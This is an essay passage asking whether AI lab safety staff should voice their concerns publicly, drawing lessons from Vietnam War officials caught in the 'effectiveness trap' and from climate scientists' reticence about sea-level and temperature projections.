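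In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier warned that regulation would put America behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it had not become law by early December. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September signed an agreement under which companies would take voluntary steps and largely police themselves. New York's councillors were considering ten bills, including one to give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law.

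On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

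## Two earlier cases with known outcomes: Vietnam officials and climate scientists

It may take years to learn whether lab staff who held back did more good than harm. Two earlier groups made similar choices, and some of the results are now known. American officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept quiet to preserve their influence, and climate scientists toned down their warnings partly to avoid sounding alarmist.

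### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and then on President Lyndon Johnson's National Security Council staff before leaving for Harvard in 1966. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?", published in *The Atlantic*, Thomson (1968) asked where the government's experts and doubters had been while it was getting into the war. He answered that some had been there all along and had wanted to stay useful.

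An official's most valuable asset in Washington was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing colleagues could whisper about a man was that he was losing his effectiveness. Officials gave way on one issue so that they could be effective on a later one. They didn't resign in protest because leaving meant losing even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. Rich and famous men whose place in history was secure behaved the same way, so ordinary career worries can't fully explain it.

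Each decision to wait can look sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks speaking up now has a 10 percent chance of stopping an escalation, and that another year of building trust would raise this to 15 percent. He waits. During that year the government sends troops, and his actual chance falls to 7.5 percent. He again expects another year to raise it by half, to about 11 percent, so he waits again. Both times, he overlooks that the policy gets harder to reverse while he waits.

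The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* that Johnson's options had narrowed drastically by July 1965. The bombing had begun months before, combat troops were already fighting, and he had staked his own credibility on the war.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, did object, and his colleagues encouraged him to be their devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time and then escalated anyway. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had liked it when his own boss called him a "favorite dove". He also acknowledged that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent.

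Senior officials also put the doubters to work on public relations, because someone with doubts seemed best able to soothe doubting intellectuals. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter who had worked on Indochina for about a decade, spent most of his time drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly argues that looking serious about safety helps AI labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

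The officials had good reason to fear speaking. In the 1940s the State Department's China experts had warned that the Communists would win the civil war, and many lost their jobs or were moved to obscure posts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars* (1993), Thomson recalled that Paul Kattenburg, who knew Vietnam best and kept voicing his doubts, ended up in a consular post in Guyana. When Vice President Hubert Humphrey sent Johnson a memo against escalation in February 1965, Johnson shut him out of discussions on Vietnam for months, and Humphrey regained his place by defending the war in public.

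### Why officials who could have resigned did not

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's article in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people in a worsening organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or object in order to change it, which he called voice. A customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of the problem, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. If he also believes the policy would be worse without him, his reason for staying grows stronger as the policy deteriorates.

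Hirschman argued that the official doves lost influence because their colleagues knew what they would say and that they would stay whatever happened. Colleagues could therefore discount their objections in advance. The doves had given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

He didn't conclude that everyone should leave. Because great powers can do so much harm, he thought it useful to have some sensible people inside when a crisis came, even if they had been spineless until then, as long as they found their courage at the decisive moment. But he expected insiders to err on the side of too much spinelessness. Joe Carlsmith's hope that Anthropic might one day sound the alarm at the right time also depends on insiders finding their courage when it matters.

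### What would count as escaping

Someone escapes the effectiveness trap by using their influence on a decision that matters while it can still be changed. This takes more than stating an objection that everyone expects, but it doesn't require resigning. If they say beforehand what would make them speak out, other people can check whether they did.

Clark Clifford's case is the best evidence from Vietnam for saving one's influence for later. Clifford, a Washington lawyer who advised Johnson, argued privately in 1965 against a large ground war, lost, and then supported the policy. Johnson trusted him enough to make him secretary of defence in March 1968, just after the Tet Offensive had shown that the enemy was far from beaten. The generals wanted about 200,000 more troops. Within weeks Clifford had turned against further escalation, and he helped persuade Johnson to refuse most of the troops,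 limit the bombing and seek talks. But Clifford had waited nearly three years, and he might not have succeeded without Tet.

Robert McNamara, Clark Clifford's predecessor as defense secretary, had lost faith in the war as early as 1967 but stayed in office and passionately defended it, according to Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009). He did not say he had lost faith until his 1995 memoir. George Ball left the State Department in autumn 1966 and kept the full extent of his dissent to himself. About 49,000 of the roughly 58,000 American deaths in the war came after 1966, along with far more Vietnamese deaths.

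It isn't clear that Ball or McNamara could have prevented those deaths by speaking out. Francis Bator, Johnson's former deputy national security adviser, argued in *No Good Choices* that Johnson's passion for his domestic programme was the key to his decisions on Vietnam. In a recorded telephone call in May 1964, Johnson said he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but didn't think the United States could get out. Ball could tell him little he didn't already suspect. Congress and the public knew much less, so the doubters might have achieved more by talking to them. An AI researcher who privately warns a chief executive about a danger the executive has already described in public is in much the same position as Ball.

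Those who resigned publicly don't have a strong record either. Four State Department officials quit in 1992 and 1993 over American policy on Bosnia. The first, George Kenney, shocked Washington, according to The Intercept (2017). But NATO did not begin its main bombing campaign until 1995, after the massacre at Srebrenica. Thomson thought that resigning over Bosnia was "a good deal less suicidal" than it would have been over Vietnam, because nobody would call the dissenters soft on communism. The risks of speaking out can change a great deal within a career, and someone who learned to keep quiet in one period may overestimate them in the next.

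### How far lab staff resemble the officials

Ball's advice had no effect unless the president took it. Much of the work safety staff do at a lab helps even if they don't influence the company's strategy. For example, a monitor that catches requests for help with a cyberattack reduces harm even if its designer has no say in when the company trains its next model. A safety engineer may therefore do more good by staying in her job than Ball did by staying in his. But her work may also make the model easier to sell, and in that respect she is more like McNamara, who ran the war while doubting it.

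Vietnam officials had evidence that outsiders lacked, as lab staff do now. But by 1967, reporters in South Vietnam could see for themselves how the war was going, and returning soldiers were describing it. Reporters cannot examine a model that a company keeps internal, so the public depends more on lab staff than it did on officials, and loses more when lab staff say nothing.

Lab staff may also have less time. An employee who expects AI to take over AI research within two years gains little from influence she plans to use in three. Waiting makes sense if she can name a specific upcoming decision, such as whether to release a model that failed a safety test, but much less sense if she is only waiting for a better moment.

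Thomson's account also gives some support for staying. As its Vietnam experts grew pessimistic, the government replaced them with "can-do guys," loyal and energetic men who knew less about the country. Something similar could happen at a lab if its most worried staff all followed Yoshua Bengio's advice to leave.

### Scientific reticence

Climate scientists had less power than these officials, but many of them also told colleagues more than they told the public. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, who led a NASA climate research institute, recalls noticing this when a lawyer questioned him in a case that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing, and the lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed with him: "Name one!" Hansen couldn't,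 although he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in conversations and emails.

Hansen had met the same reticence in the late 1980s, after he told Congress that human activity was already warming the world. Scientists at a conference told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot. It bothered them that Hansen was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's home town read Kerr's article and thought it showed Hansen was wrong. Leahy and Alfour likewise complained in 2023 that a person who speaks plainly about AI looks like an outlier when colleagues who agree say nothing.

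Hansen thought scientists had learned caution from what happened to less cautious colleagues. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed cautious researchers were also more successful at getting funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

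He mainly criticised sea-level projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. It left out rapid changes in how ice sheets flow because it judged that scientists understood them too poorly to quantify. The IPCC disclosed this in its report, but many journalists presented the figures as a reduced forecast.

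Hansen offered a calculation of his own. If ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and this amount doubled every decade, the total after nine decades would be

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 centimetres

He admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time, and so far the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise has not doubled that quickly. Around 2020 they were still adding about a millimetre a year, roughly the rate he started from. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise by 2100 at 63 to 101 centimetres if emissions were very high, and said it could not rule out nearly 2 metres. The IPCC's 2007 range now looks too low, but Hansen's five metres looks much too high.

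"Reticence is fine for IPCC," Hansen wrote, because its caution made people accept its conclusions. But he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate report in plain language.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Five years later, a team of historians and scientists including Brysse and Oreskes looked for evidence of the tendency Hansen had described. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), they collected earlier studies that compared projections, mostly from the IPCC, with what then happened.

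| Subject | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | A range of warming from 1990 (2001 report) | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Temperature | The IPCC's first report, in 1990 | Less warming than projected |
| Arctic summer sea ice | A gradual decline | A record low in 2007, below the IPCC's worst case |
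| Carbon dioxide emissions | Scenarios from low to high | Close to the high end until the 2008 financial crisis |
| Hurricanes | Probably stronger storms | No clear error in either direction |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that when they are wrong, they are more likely to have underestimated change than overestimated it. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the earlier studies used much of the same data and covered short periods in which one unusual year could matter a lot. Arctic ice set another record low in 2012, while the paper was under review, but that record still stood in 2025.

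The team attributed the bias mostly to professional values. Scientists admire restraint, so they demand more evidence for a startling conclusion than for a dull one. Geologists had resisted the idea that a meteorite killed off the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry was pressing them to play it down. If this explanation is right, most of the bias wasn't strategic reticence, because the climate scientists believed their own cautious figures.

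One interview does describe strategic reticence. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole over Antarctica, said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed the difference to the danger of crying wolf. Brysse and colleagues asked in response, "What is credibility being preserved for?" Thomson could have asked the same question about effectiveness.

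They also described a false alarm. On 3 February 1992 NASA announced that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The warning hurt NASA's reputation, but it may still have done good. Eight days after the announcement, President George H. W. Bush brought forward the American phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals to the end of 1995, although his administration had other reasons to do so. An Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011.

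### The temperature forecasts were mostly right

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures up to 2017. Ten matched what happened, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little. If climate scientists understated everything, these forecasts should all have been too low.

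Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about future emissions, which climate models don't predict. To allow for this, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how strongly temperature responded in each model and in the real world:

response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the warming in degrees, Δ*F* is the extra heating from human activity in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.8 degrees of warming from 2 watts of extra heating, and the world then warmed by 0.6 degrees from 1.5 watts. The response is 1.48 degrees in both cases, so the model projected too much warming only because its assumed emissions were too high. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Hansen's central scenario from 1988 projected more warming than occurred, but his model matched observations once the team corrected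 for the heating he had assumed.

These results rule out a general habit of understatement. In a review for Science Feedback, Alexis Berg of Harvard criticised an article claiming that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, and wrote that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The clearest understatement was about sea level, where the models were poor and the authors chose to leave out what they couldn't calculate.

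### How far lab staff resemble climate scientists

Predicting AI takeover is more like predicting the loss of the ice sheets than predicting global temperature. Researchers have no tested model of it, and the worst outcome is so extreme that a careful person may prefer not to give a number. But satellites measure the mass of the ice sheets every month, so glaciologists can find out whether they were too cautious. Nobody will be able to check Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10 percent this way, so the public needs to hear such estimates from the people who hold them.

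Climate scientists were also more open about what they left out. A close reader of the 2007 report could learn that it excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and outside researchers soon published higher estimates using public data. If lab staff leave out what they have seen in an unreleased model, outsiders may not know that anything is missing. The IPCC could also correct itself in its next report, six or seven years later. Many lab staff expect to have less time than that.

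Critics can dismiss lab staff's warnings about AI as advertising for their employers' products. This gives staff a reason to worry about sounding alarmist that Hansen, who wasn't selling fossil fuels, didn't have. But people who build a dangerous technology owe the public more candour about it than people who only study one.

In the 2023 dispute, Hubinger made a comparison with climate change that gives lab staff a reason to say how worried they are. He also claimed that pressing scientists to endorse drastic remedies backfired. The studies of past projections can't test that claim, because they compare forecasts with the weather and the sea and don't measure how voters reacted to what scientists asked for.
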